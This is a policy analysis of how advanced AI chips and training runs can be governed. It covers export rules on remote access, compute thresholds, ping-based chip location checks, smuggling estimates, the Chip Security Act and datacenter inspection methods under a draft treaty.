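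"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, because an earlier rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The threshold looks less strict as a limit on training. At half their peak speed, 750 H100s could perform the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that went into DeepSeek-R1 in about two months. A Chinese company could rent slightly less than the limit and train a model with that much compute without anyone needing a licence under the new control.

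The rule limits computing speed, while the EU threshold is based on the total arithmetic used to train one model. A speed limit helps enforcement because the datacenter can apply it before a run starts, and because it covers customers who run finished models as well as those who train new ones.

Private companies do much of the checking. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters are expected to keep records of how a foreign datacenter vets its customers, including those customers' direct and indirect owners. In WilmerHale's reading, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use if the datacenter will not supply enough information. An operator that later starts serving a restricted company above the threshold needs a licence for chips it already has, and operators that were doing so before the rule have 90 days to get one.

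The checks also extend past the direct customer. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule covers customers who train or provide models for a restricted company. A datacenter operator in Singapore that rents chips to a local start-up therefore has to ask who the start-up works for. The one notable exemption is for systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops. The exporter has to report these arrangements to BIS, but a customer's name and ownership don't show whether it uses the chips only for recommendations.

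The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale notes that BIS backed the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new powers, but then issued the rule without them. BIS also says its 2023 controls already prohibited such rentals, a claim that surprised companies that had read its earlier advice. The rule's licence requirement applies only to chips that go abroad, while the House bill's definition would also let Commerce control foreign customers' access to chips inside the United States.

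Congress may still provide firmer authority. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed. The Act includes its own limits on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips. Lau and colleagues describe the updated text as a permanent ban on remote access to the most advanced chips.

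All of these measures select customers by nationality. A group in a friendly country with no links to a restricted company could rent thousands of chips for a dangerous project without triggering them.

### How a large run can stay out of sight

The simplest way to avoid a cloud report is to divide the work. A customer planning a 10²⁶ FLOP run could use five cloud companies for 5.6 million H100-hours each, and none of them would reach the 7-million-hour warning in the example above. Training at all five sites at once is difficult because the chips have to exchange corrections constantly. But the customer can use the sites in turn, training for a few weeks at the first, then copying the partly trained weights to the second and continuing there, which doesn't require a fast connection between sites.

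BIS anticipated part of this problem by writing a rule that adds up computing power across "linked" datacenters, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Four unrelated companies that each rent 700 H100s to the same customer would probably not count as linked. BIS can tell individual companies by letter that they need a licence, but it first has to learn about the arrangement. A central office that received every company's reports and added them up by owner would detect the split, as long as the customer used its real identity and all the cloud companies were in countries that shared their records.

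A developer can also get a capable model without a large training run of its own by using distillation, which means training a small model on a large model's answers. Suppose the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example writes a trillion tokens of answers, and a developer uses them to train a 10-billion-parameter model. Writing the answers takes about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, because producing each token takes only the two operations per weight needed for a prediction. Training the small model takes another 6 × 10²² FLOP. Together, these steps take less than 3% of the compute used to train the large model. The small model will usually be weaker than the large one, but it may keep much of the large model's ability at the task the developer cares about.

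The same difficulty arises with post-training and heavy use. The example model needs only 10²⁴ FLOP of further training to reach the EU threshold, so its legal status depends on whether its developer counts the later stages. If a different company downloads the weights and trains them further, the first developer's report will not show it. Using extra compute to run a finished model, the loophole that *Beyond Training* describes, adds nothing to its training compute.

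### Do compute thresholds still track danger?

Recent critics of compute thresholds disagree about what is wrong with them. Ansari argues that the EU's threshold rests on three doubtful assumptions: that training compute can be measured reliably, that 10²⁵ FLOP separates riskier models from safer ones, and that this dividing line will stay accurate. The compute used for the largest models has doubled about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more models every year. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, recommend raising the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. At that rate, growth in compute would offset the tenfold increase in about 20 months.

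By contrast, Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, suggest that a threshold of 10²⁶ already misses models that matter. Raising the threshold would spare more harmless models but miss more dangerous ones. Lowering it would do the reverse, so no single threshold can satisfy both groups of critics.

Supporters usually defend compute thresholds as only a first filter. A developer can calculate training compute before the run begins, when there is no model to test, and the calculation takes little effort. Officials can then examine the few models above the threshold and exempt the harmless ones. The EU's AI Act works somewhat like this. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", but its developer can contest the presumption.

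This defence works much better for harmless models that the filter selects than for dangerous models that it misses. A developer whose harmless model is selected loses some time and money on tests, but nobody examines a dangerous model that is missed. A filter therefore needs a low threshold and a mild first consequence, such as a short report. The defence applies less well to the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, because no later test can show that a model was harmless if it was never trained.

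A second trigger, Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, would catch some models that a compute filter misses, such as a small but capable model from OpenAI. It would not cover a little-known company that distilled a comparable model for a few million dollars.

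## How can AI chips be tracked, and how well does it work?

The third level of a nonproliferation regime tracks the chips themselves, because reports from developers and cloud companies don't cover chips whose owners report to nobody. Officials can keep a register of who owns each chip, or send each chip a signal and time the response. The United States is close to requiring some kind of tracking for the advanced chips it exports, mainly to stop smuggling to China.

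### A register from factory to owner

A chip register works much like a car register. The manufacturer opens an entry when it gives a new chip its serial number. The chip designer, server builder, distributor and final buyer then each record the transfer, so the entry always names a current owner and an address. The think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip, which is more modest than the draft treaty's full register.

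New chips are fairly easy to register because so few factories make them. In 2023 the Taiwanese company TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Officials with access to its production records would know how many chips should be on the register and would notice if a batch were missing. But a chipmaker does not always know who its real customer is. CSIS repeats an allegation that the Chinese company Huawei obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, a register that relied on the paperwork would have listed those chips under false owners. A register would also leave out chips from Chinese factories unless China took part.

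Chips already on the market are much harder to register. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) implies a world stock of roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, since it puts 660,000 at about 3% of the total. Officials would have to trace those chips through distributors and resellers, some of which no longer exist. Honest owners could declare their chips, but smugglers have no reason to. Waiting for old chips to wear out would also be slow. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that servers with Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chip have tripled in price.

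A register shows where a chip should be, but someone still has to check that it is there. Nvidia counted about 86,000 chips at the sites of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company now under criminal investigation in the United States. However, Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that American authorities have also hidden tracking devices in selected server shipments. Counting by hand is slow, and hidden trackers help only with shipments that officials already suspect.

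### Timing a chip's answer

Ping-based location verification would check every chip automatically. It uses "landmark" servers, which are computers at known places around the world. GPS would be more precise, but AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* gives two reasons for avoiding it: people can fake GPS signals, and the real signals often cannot get through a datacenter's walls. A ping check has five steps:

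1. The manufacturer builds a secret cryptographic key into the chip and keeps a matching public key, which can check the chip's signatures but cannot produce them.
2. A landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The number is new each time, so nobody can prepare the answer in advance.
4. The server stops the timer when the answer arrives, then checks the signature to confirm which chip's key produced it.
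5. The server works out the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The last step relies on a physical limit. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, and they have to go both ways, so:

greatest possible distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × signal speed

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 0.005 seconds × 200,000 km per second = 1,000 km of the landmark. If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta, but not in mainland China or on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is nearly 2,000 km away. A cheat might use a radio link, whose signals travel at the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. That would raise the limit to 1,500 km, still short of Hainan.

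The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its response, but cannot make it seem nearer. If a smuggler moves a chip from Malaysia to Shenzhen and leaves a computer in Malaysia to forward the pings, the signal still has to travel to Shenzhen and back, and the extra time reveals that the chip has moved.

In practice the reply usually takes longer than the distance requires. Cables take detours, and routers and signing add delay, so a chip only 200 km away may also take 10 milliseconds to reply. A fast reply can therefore show that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one does not prove that anyone has moved it. More landmarks help because each reply sets a maximum distance from that landmark, and the chip must lie within all of these limits. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports a finding by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology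 (CSET) that even in the best conditions such a system could hardly locate a chip to within less than about 20 km. An unexplained delay of 0.2 milliseconds adds 20 km to the estimated distance.

This precision is enough to tell Singapore from China, but it may not be enough near a border. Hanoi is roughly 140 km from China, so a chip there would have to respond to a landmark server in the city within 1.4 milliseconds for officials to rule out that it had been moved to China.

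### What the answer leaves out

A successful ping shows that a response signed with a particular chip's key came from a particular region. With a register, officials can connect that region to a named owner, and repeated pings show when the chip was online. Pings do not show what the chip was computing or for whom. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server, which would return the same ping whether it was running cloud services for an American company or belonged to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

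This gap is large even if the only goal is to keep computing power from China. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* attributes two-fifths of China's AI compute to chips rented abroad. Those chips are where they should be, so only customer checks like those in the November rule can catch a forbidden rental. The gap is larger still for a general nonproliferation regime, because a company that trained a dangerous model on legally bought chips at its declared address would pass every location check.

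A chip cannot report its location when it is switched off or disconnected from the internet, so a smuggler can hide it by keeping it offline. Regulators could treat a missing report as a warning, but chips also stop reporting when they break down or sit in a warehouse. If 1% of 100,000 monitored chips were not reporting for innocent reasons, inspectors would have 1,000 false leads.

A more skilled smuggler could copy the chip's secret key. Tee and Happel explain in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip can potentially extract it. An ordinary computer in Malaysia could then sign the answers while the real chip worked in China, and the answers would arrive as quickly as if the chip were in Malaysia. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by measurable quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype recognised chips it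 had seen before with up to 100% accuracy, but the tests were small and are not yet evidence that the method would work on hundreds of thousands of chips.

### What CSET concluded, and what tracking would cost

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen give the most thorough public assessment of tracking methods in CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). They judge each method by whether officials can confirm a chip's location themselves (verifiability), whether the location is precise enough (accuracy), whether the method resists tampering (security), and whether officials can repeat the check as often as they need (repeatability).

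Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared ping-based verification with physical inspections, other geolocation methods, inventory software, mail-in inspections and video inspections. They found pings and physical inspections the most feasible. Some of the others did worse because a video of a server rack doesn't prove which country the rack is in, and a chip sent by post proves only that its owner could send it. Physical inspections avoid these problems, but someone has to travel to each site. CSET therefore recommends a central ping system, with inspectors to follow up the leads it produces. Pings are cheaper than inspections over time, and the savings grow with the number of chips.

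The CSET researchers also considered who should run the system. When a chip is resold several times, each seller can claim that the next owner is responsible for reporting it. The researchers propose that one body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, know the intended location of every chip and verify it. A third party certified by BIS would operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. At first, companies could choose their own method while industry tested the options, and BIS could later mandate the ones that worked.

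CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial". IAPS's earlier paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* was less cautious. It estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. At the draft treaty's price, $1 million buys only 32 H100s. The two assessments are not quite comparable, since CSET's recommended system also needs inspectors to pursue leads. But cost is probably not the strongest objection. Even $100 million, a hundred times the IAPS figure, would be only 4% of the $2.5 billion in servers that, according to American prosecutors, employees of the company Supermicro sold to a front company supplying China.

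A better reason for caution is that a cheap system might catch few smugglers. CSET expects location verification to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns that its shortcomings limit its net value and have received too little attention. This seems right, since pings would work best against careless smugglers and companies that want to keep buying chips legally. They would be much less effective against a well-funded group that can extract keys or is willing to keep its chips offline.

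Even so, the current alternative is very weak. Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that BIS has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Pings would at least identify the chips that are very likely still in an approved country, so inspectors could concentrate on the rest.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

The value of tracking also depends on how many chips are smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's total AI compute.

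Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two calculations. One estimates how many chips are diverted from legitimate suppliers. Indictments and press investigations describe nearly 300,000 missing or diverted H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI assumes that such cases reveal about a quarter of all diversion, though the share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. Epoch AI's median for this calculation is about 530,000, well below the 1.2 million that dividing 300,000 by a quarter would give, partly because some allegations may be false and some of the chips may never have reached China.

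The other calculation starts with the grey market inside China. Epoch AI multiplies the number of vendors, somewhere between 38 and 150 in 2024, by the number of chips each sells in a year, which could be anywhere from about 200 to 12,000. It then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling, which gives a median estimate of about 700,000 chips.

The agreement between the two calculations is encouraging, but agreement with other published estimates is weaker support because the estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took its method for the grey market largely from CNAS, and the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria projected CNAS's 2024 figure forward. An error in CNAS's assumptions about vendors could therefore affect all three estimates. The table gives the estimates in H100-equivalents, with 90% ranges in brackets.

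| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| Zakaria | Uses the CNAS figure | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The investigative nonprofit C4ADS (2026) instead counted chips it found in documents. Chinese procurement records showed universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Trade data showed 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These numbers are far smaller than Epoch AI's, but C4ADS included only chips that the records named explicitly and says its findings almost certainly understate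 the total. The findings show that smuggling happens and which routes it takes, but they are not much use for estimating its size.

Nvidia disputes that smuggling is a serious problem. It told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products, which it called "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has at home. But court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors have found. Epoch AI's median estimate, which also allows for undetected smuggling, is that smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute.

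For nonproliferation, the size of individual purchases matters as well as the total. Epoch AI notes that one vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. If these were H100s running at half their peak speed, 300 of them could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft treaty's limit for a training run, in about 39 days. A tracking system that stopped only the largest shipments would still let many buyers exceed that limit.

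### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster sponsored a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. The vote was unanimous, according to Foster in The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China's access* (2026). The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that go abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to tell whether someone has illegally diverted a chip.

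Under the text, site inspections or sworn statements from companies could be used instead of pings, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the blogger Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that the text calls for "periodic" audits but does not require them to be unannounced, so companies that know the date can prepare.

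In early December, congressional leaders added the Act to the same defence bill as the AI Overwatch Act. The agreed version, as Eastland describes it, would make Commerce require either location tracking or inventory monitoring. The choice matters because CSET found inventory tools less robust than pings. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) objects that adding the Act to the defence bill has stifled debate about it.

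The chip industry's main objection is technical. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had been much more confident in private. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), he recalled its representatives saying "yeah, of course we can do this" during technical discussions. His account alone is weak evidence, because he sponsors the bill, he says Nvidia never put this in writing, and the company did not respond when asked to confirm it.

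Nvidia's own software is stronger evidence that chips can be located. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia had privately demonstrated a tool that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. The company planned to offer it first for its newer Blackwell chips and was looking for ways to support older models. Nvidia announced the product, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as optional software for customers. The tool shows that Nvidia can locate chips whose owners cooperate, but not whether tracking works when owners tamper with their chips. The industry's complaint that the requirements are untested is therefore still partly valid.

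On 30 November 2026, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool compulsory for some foreign customers. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the requirement applies to certain specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States, and that the Commerce Department will be able to audit the results. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there. It said the tool already covered more than 100,000 datacenter chips. This is a small share of the tens of millions of Nvidia chips that the company says are in service in approved countries.

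The requirement puts tracking into use before the law does, but Nvidia had not disclosed any penalties for customers who refuse, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes. Nvidia also earns money from the customers it is checking, the sort of conflict of interest that CSET wants to avoid by having a certified third party run the servers.

### From finding a chip to switching it off

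If a ping places an exported chip in China, American officials can investigate the seller and block later shipments, but the chip keeps running. Infobae points out that the Chip Security Act would not enable anyone to disable it.

Foster plans to propose a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. Each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. Every chip could, for instance, carry a digitally signed permission that expired after, say, 30 days and was renewed automatically only if the owner was in good standing. If the chip could not compute without a valid permission, the licence could fix the main weakness of pings, which is that a smuggler can avoid them by keeping the chip offline. This depends on the smuggler being unable to remove the check from the chip.

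Unlike location tracking, Foster's licence would also let the issuer shut down a datacenter by declining to renew its permissions. A technical failure at the issuer could also shut one down, and someone who stole the issuer's signing key could license smuggled chips. The licence would apply to the use of a chip, whereas the developer licences discussed earlier apply to making or releasing a model.

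The Act's supporters say it includes nothing of this kind. The advocacy group CAIS Action Fund argues that ping software would only confirm a chip's approximate region. It says the software creates no kill switch or backdoor and would not let anyone see which models the chip trains or what data it processes. This follows from how pings work, because the server sends a number and times the answer but does not tell the chip to stop. The committee's text also asks for a way to verify whether someone has diverted a chip, which does not require the ability to disable it.

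Foreign buyers may not find this reassuring. In July 2025, before Nvidia announced its tool, China's cyber regulator summoned the company over what it called "serious security issues". Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, quotes the regulator's claim that Nvidia's chips could be located and shut down remotely. The regulator attributed the claim to unnamed American experts, and Nvidia denies that its chips have backdoors. But Foster's plan would give future chips a shutdown mechanism much like the one the regulator described, so a buyer who trusts today's location software still has to consider what a later law might add to it.

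## What can inspectors learn inside a datacenter?

A location check can show that a chip is in Singapore, but inspectors need access to the building or its machines to find out whether the chip is training a dangerous model. The fourth level of a nonproliferation regime gives them that access. First, the owner declares the site and inspectors count the chips. Cameras and seals then keep the chips in place, and workload verification shows what kind of computing they do. Each stage exposes more of the owner's secrets to the inspectors.

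The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out these stages in detail. It would start as an agreement between the United States and China, which would be the first members of its Executive Council. A Coalition Technical Body would coordinate the checks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve in writing any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. For further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect, the limit would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had taken more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Anyone can download the weights of many of them, so the draft only tries to stop people from modifying them heavily.

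### Which sites would owners have to declare?

The draft defines any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents as a "covered chip cluster", which has to be in a declared facility. Chips belong to the same set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on one task over a network. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)'s *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100s to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The rule would therefore affect the best-equipped academics as well as companies.

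A large datacenter could stay where it is, under the same owner. A laboratory with 24 chips might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments would have 120 days to find all covered clusters and submit a register of them. After that, they would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved AI chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials certified their destruction, so that an owner couldn't report chips as broken, then repair them and use them somewhere else.

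A country that declares its sites reveals to the other country how much computing power each one has. That is a military secret if the site belongs to an army or an intelligence agency. Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep AI facilities away from other sensitive equipment, such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can visit later without seeing that equipment.

Some owners will not declare their chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts, which requires power lines that satellites can see. At the same rate, 16 H100s need only about 21 kilowatts, as much as three home chargers for electric cars. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard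 to find. For small clusters, the authorities would depend on sales records, informants and undercover purchases.

### Is 16 chips the right cut-off?

A simple calculation tests the cut-off. Suppose that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, which is about 40% of its peak with 16-bit numbers. Then:

16 chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second × 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP a year

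Sixteen chips would pass the 10²² threshold in about 18 days but take about five years to reach the banned level. Larger clusters would reach both much sooner, so the draft's appendix would have officials find them first.

| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10²² FLOP (monitored) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP (banned) | Target date for registering it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Day 1 |
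| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 3 days | 289 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Year 2 |

Scher and colleagues assume that each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, half its peak speed with 8-bit numbers. At that speed, 16 chips take 7.3 days to reach the monitored threshold and two years to reach the ban. Officials would register most of the smaller clusters just before those clusters could finish a banned run. The appendix also allows two years for finding the smallest clusters, although the treaty text requires all of them within 120 days.

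At either speed, the cut-off works well against a single group trying to train a model from scratch on a few hidden chips, because the authorities would have two to five years to find it. The cut-off does much less to enforce the 10²² threshold. The draft requires a report of every run above that size, but nobody monitors a set of 16 chips, so its owner could pass the threshold within three weeks without anyone noticing. The drafters accept this because models trained with about 10²² FLOP have so far appeared harmless.

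The ban on further training of existing models has a more serious gap. Sixteen chips can reach 10²³ FLOP in about six months at the slower speed and about ten weeks at the faster one. A small group could download a strong open-weight model and retrain it past the legal limit in a rented office, without owning enough chips to have to declare them.

Ten sets of 16 chips in different buildings could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in six months if someone found a way to train efficiently over ordinary internet connections. The draft would count them as a single cluster, which would make them illegal, but officials would still have to discover that they were connected.

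The cut-off will also weaken as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years, which 16 chips could perform in under seven months. To preserve the five-year delay, the cut-off would have to fall to fewer than two H100s. MIRI puts one H100 at three to ten times the capacity of most home computers, so the rule would soon come close to covering computers that individuals own. The draft would restrict research to slow this trend, and it lets the technical body lower the cut-off, perhaps to eight chips. Without a slowdown, 16 chips is a reasonable limit for only a year or two.

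### Counting the chips and keeping them in place

On their first visit, inspectors would compare the chips' serial numbers with the register. They could check a random sample instead of every chip. If the owner had removed 5% of the chips, looking for 100 of them would give inspectors a 99.4% chance of finding at least one missing. The visit would also show inspectors how the owner arranges, connects and cools the machines, which might be useful to a competitor.

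A count can go out of date once the inspectors leave, so cameras would monitor the racks, and guards from both sides would check equipment entering or leaving. Seals would show whether anyone had opened a machine, though they would not prevent it. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. In a datacenter, the footage would also show when the owner expanded the site and how often machines failed.

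Inspectors can also check electricity use. They can calculate how much power the declared chips should need, and a higher reading may mean there are undeclared chips. This works poorly if the building contains chips of different ages or many ordinary computers, and the draft asks governments to avoid mixing AI chips with other hardware.

### Working out what the chips compute

Training and inference use the same basic arithmetic, so an inspector cannot tell them apart by looking at a rack. The most direct solution is to let the inspector read the code, but the code and the files it uses can include a model's design and weights, which a government might guard as closely as the location of its nuclear weapons. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that reveal less.

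One method limits the connections over which chips exchange corrections during training. For a model with 100 billion weights, one set of corrections is about 200 gigabytes, while an answer to a user is only a few bytes per word fragment. Inspectors could divide a datacenter into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and a slow link to the outside. One exchange of corrections over a link of one gigabit per second would take nearly half an hour, and a large training run needs many thousands of exchanges. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this method especially promising because it needs only existing network equipment, cameras and visits.

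The method has drawbacks. Models that handle images and video need faster links, and developers may learn to train with fewer exchanges. It also works poorly with the draft treaty's low limits, because a pod of 128 chips can train a model on its own. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, the pod would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven and a half months. Separate pods would prevent a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take one pod about 60 years. To enforce a ban at 10²⁴, inspectors would need much smaller pods or additional checks inside each one.

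Inspectors could instead try to account for all of a site's computing. The operator would record every job, and would have to show that the computing left unconfirmed was too little for a banned run. A site with 10,000 H100s performs about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, at the same speed as before. A banned run is about 3% of that, so inspectors would have to confirm 97% of the site's work. At a site with 100,000 chips, they would have to confirm 99.7%.

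Even honest records may not be accurate enough to detect cheating. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that its developer counts as 10²⁵ FLOP may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is five times the draft's limit, so a developer could hide a banned run in it.

Inspectors can confirm that a recorded training job is genuine by repeating parts of it. The operator provides the code, the training data and copies of the weights saved along the way. The inspectors pick a segment, rerun it from one saved copy, and check whether the result matches the next. They also check that the first weights were random, because an operator could otherwise present one long run as several short ones. Repeating segments takes far less computing than the original job, but it involves the developer's most valuable files, so it would have to take place in a datacenter that both countries trusted not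 to leak them.

Inspectors could also recognise permitted work by its pattern of power use and network traffic. They would read the code once, record both measurements while it ran, and later check only that new readings matched. If inspectors never read the code, an operator could probably disguise training as inference by running the training about 20% slower, a slowdown that a state could easily tolerate.

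A more ambitious proposal is to seal each AI chip, or a whole server, in a box with a small secure processor. This processor would monitor or restrict what the chip did, and the box would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. Each country would have to be confident that the other had not built in a secret way around the controls.

The table compares these checks. Its readiness ratings come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and date from November 2024, so the times are measured from that month.

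| Check | What the inspector sees | Secrets at risk | Feasibility and time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of sites and chips | Location, owner, number and type of chips | A country's total computing power, military sites | High, under 1 year |
| Counting chips | Serial numbers, machines | Layout and suppliers | High, under 1 year |
| Monitoring the exits | Equipment that enters or leaves | Expansion plans, repairs | High, under 2 years |
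| Tamper-evident seals and packaging | Whether anyone has opened a machine | Very little | High, 1–5 years |
| Slow links between pods | Cables and network equipment | Network design | High, under 1 year |
| Power and traffic patterns | Code once, then readings | Code, working schedule | High, under 2 years |
| Reading the code | Programs, possibly data | Nearly everything about a model | Medium, 1–2 years |
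| Repeating parts of a job | Whether the record is true | Weights, code and data, if the trusted site leaks | Medium, 1–5 years |
| Secure processor in a sealed box | Whatever the processor reports | Little, unless it has a hidden flaw | Medium, 2–5 years |

Some of these dates have probably slipped. A 2024 estimate put secure controls built into chips two to five years away. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues wrote that they knew of no significant progress since that estimate, and that their best guess was still two to five years from then.

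Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify rules about what datacenters compute, but could after five years of serious effort. This sounds more pessimistic than *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which describes many agreements as verifiable even if governments need them very soon. The papers differ mainly in how much secrecy they assume. Inspectors who may walk around a site and read its code need little new technology. Harack and colleagues want a system that armies and intelligence agencies would also accept, which requires equipment nobody has yet installed on a large scale.

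### Can inspectors check compliance without learning secrets?

A government might refuse inspections even if it intended to obey the treaty, because what the inspectors learned could help a rival in a later war. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies this argument from arms control research to AI. Someone who measures a datacenter's chips and network traffic could work out how quickly a country can assemble computing power, which sites support its military, and how a leading laboratory organises its training. Even summary figures could help a rival, who could combine them with satellite images and hiring data to estimate when a laboratory will finish its next model, or store the figures for better AI systems to analyse years later.

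Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. A country that fears spying provides less data, which makes its rival less certain that the country is complying. The rival then demands more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better monitoring technology does not necessarily help, because the same analysis that detects a banned run can also uncover more secrets.

One solution is to use neutral inspectors. Staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, have a duty of confidentiality and can face criminal penalties for leaks. The draft treaty makes little use of this solution, because its technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to both the American and Chinese governments. This would help each government trust the results, but would leave them few secrets from each other at monitored sites.

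Another reply is to limit what inspectors can take away. Under the draft, inspectors reviewing a training run could not remove data or storage devices from the site. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Inspectors could also live at the site and have little contact with home. These rules would make it harder to steal a model's weights, which fill many gigabytes, but an inspector could still remember a clever training method.

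The most complete reply is the jointly built datacenter that Harack and colleagues propose, which would report only whether an operator had complied. A check would have four steps:

1. When a datacenter runs a job, trusted hardware produces a short code from the program and data, called a cryptographic commitment. The code does not reveal the data, but different data would produce a different code.
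2. The operator gives the code to the other country and keeps the data secret.
3. Later, the operator loads the data into the joint datacenter, which confirms that the data matches the code.
4. It then runs the agreed tests and reports only whether the job followed the rules.

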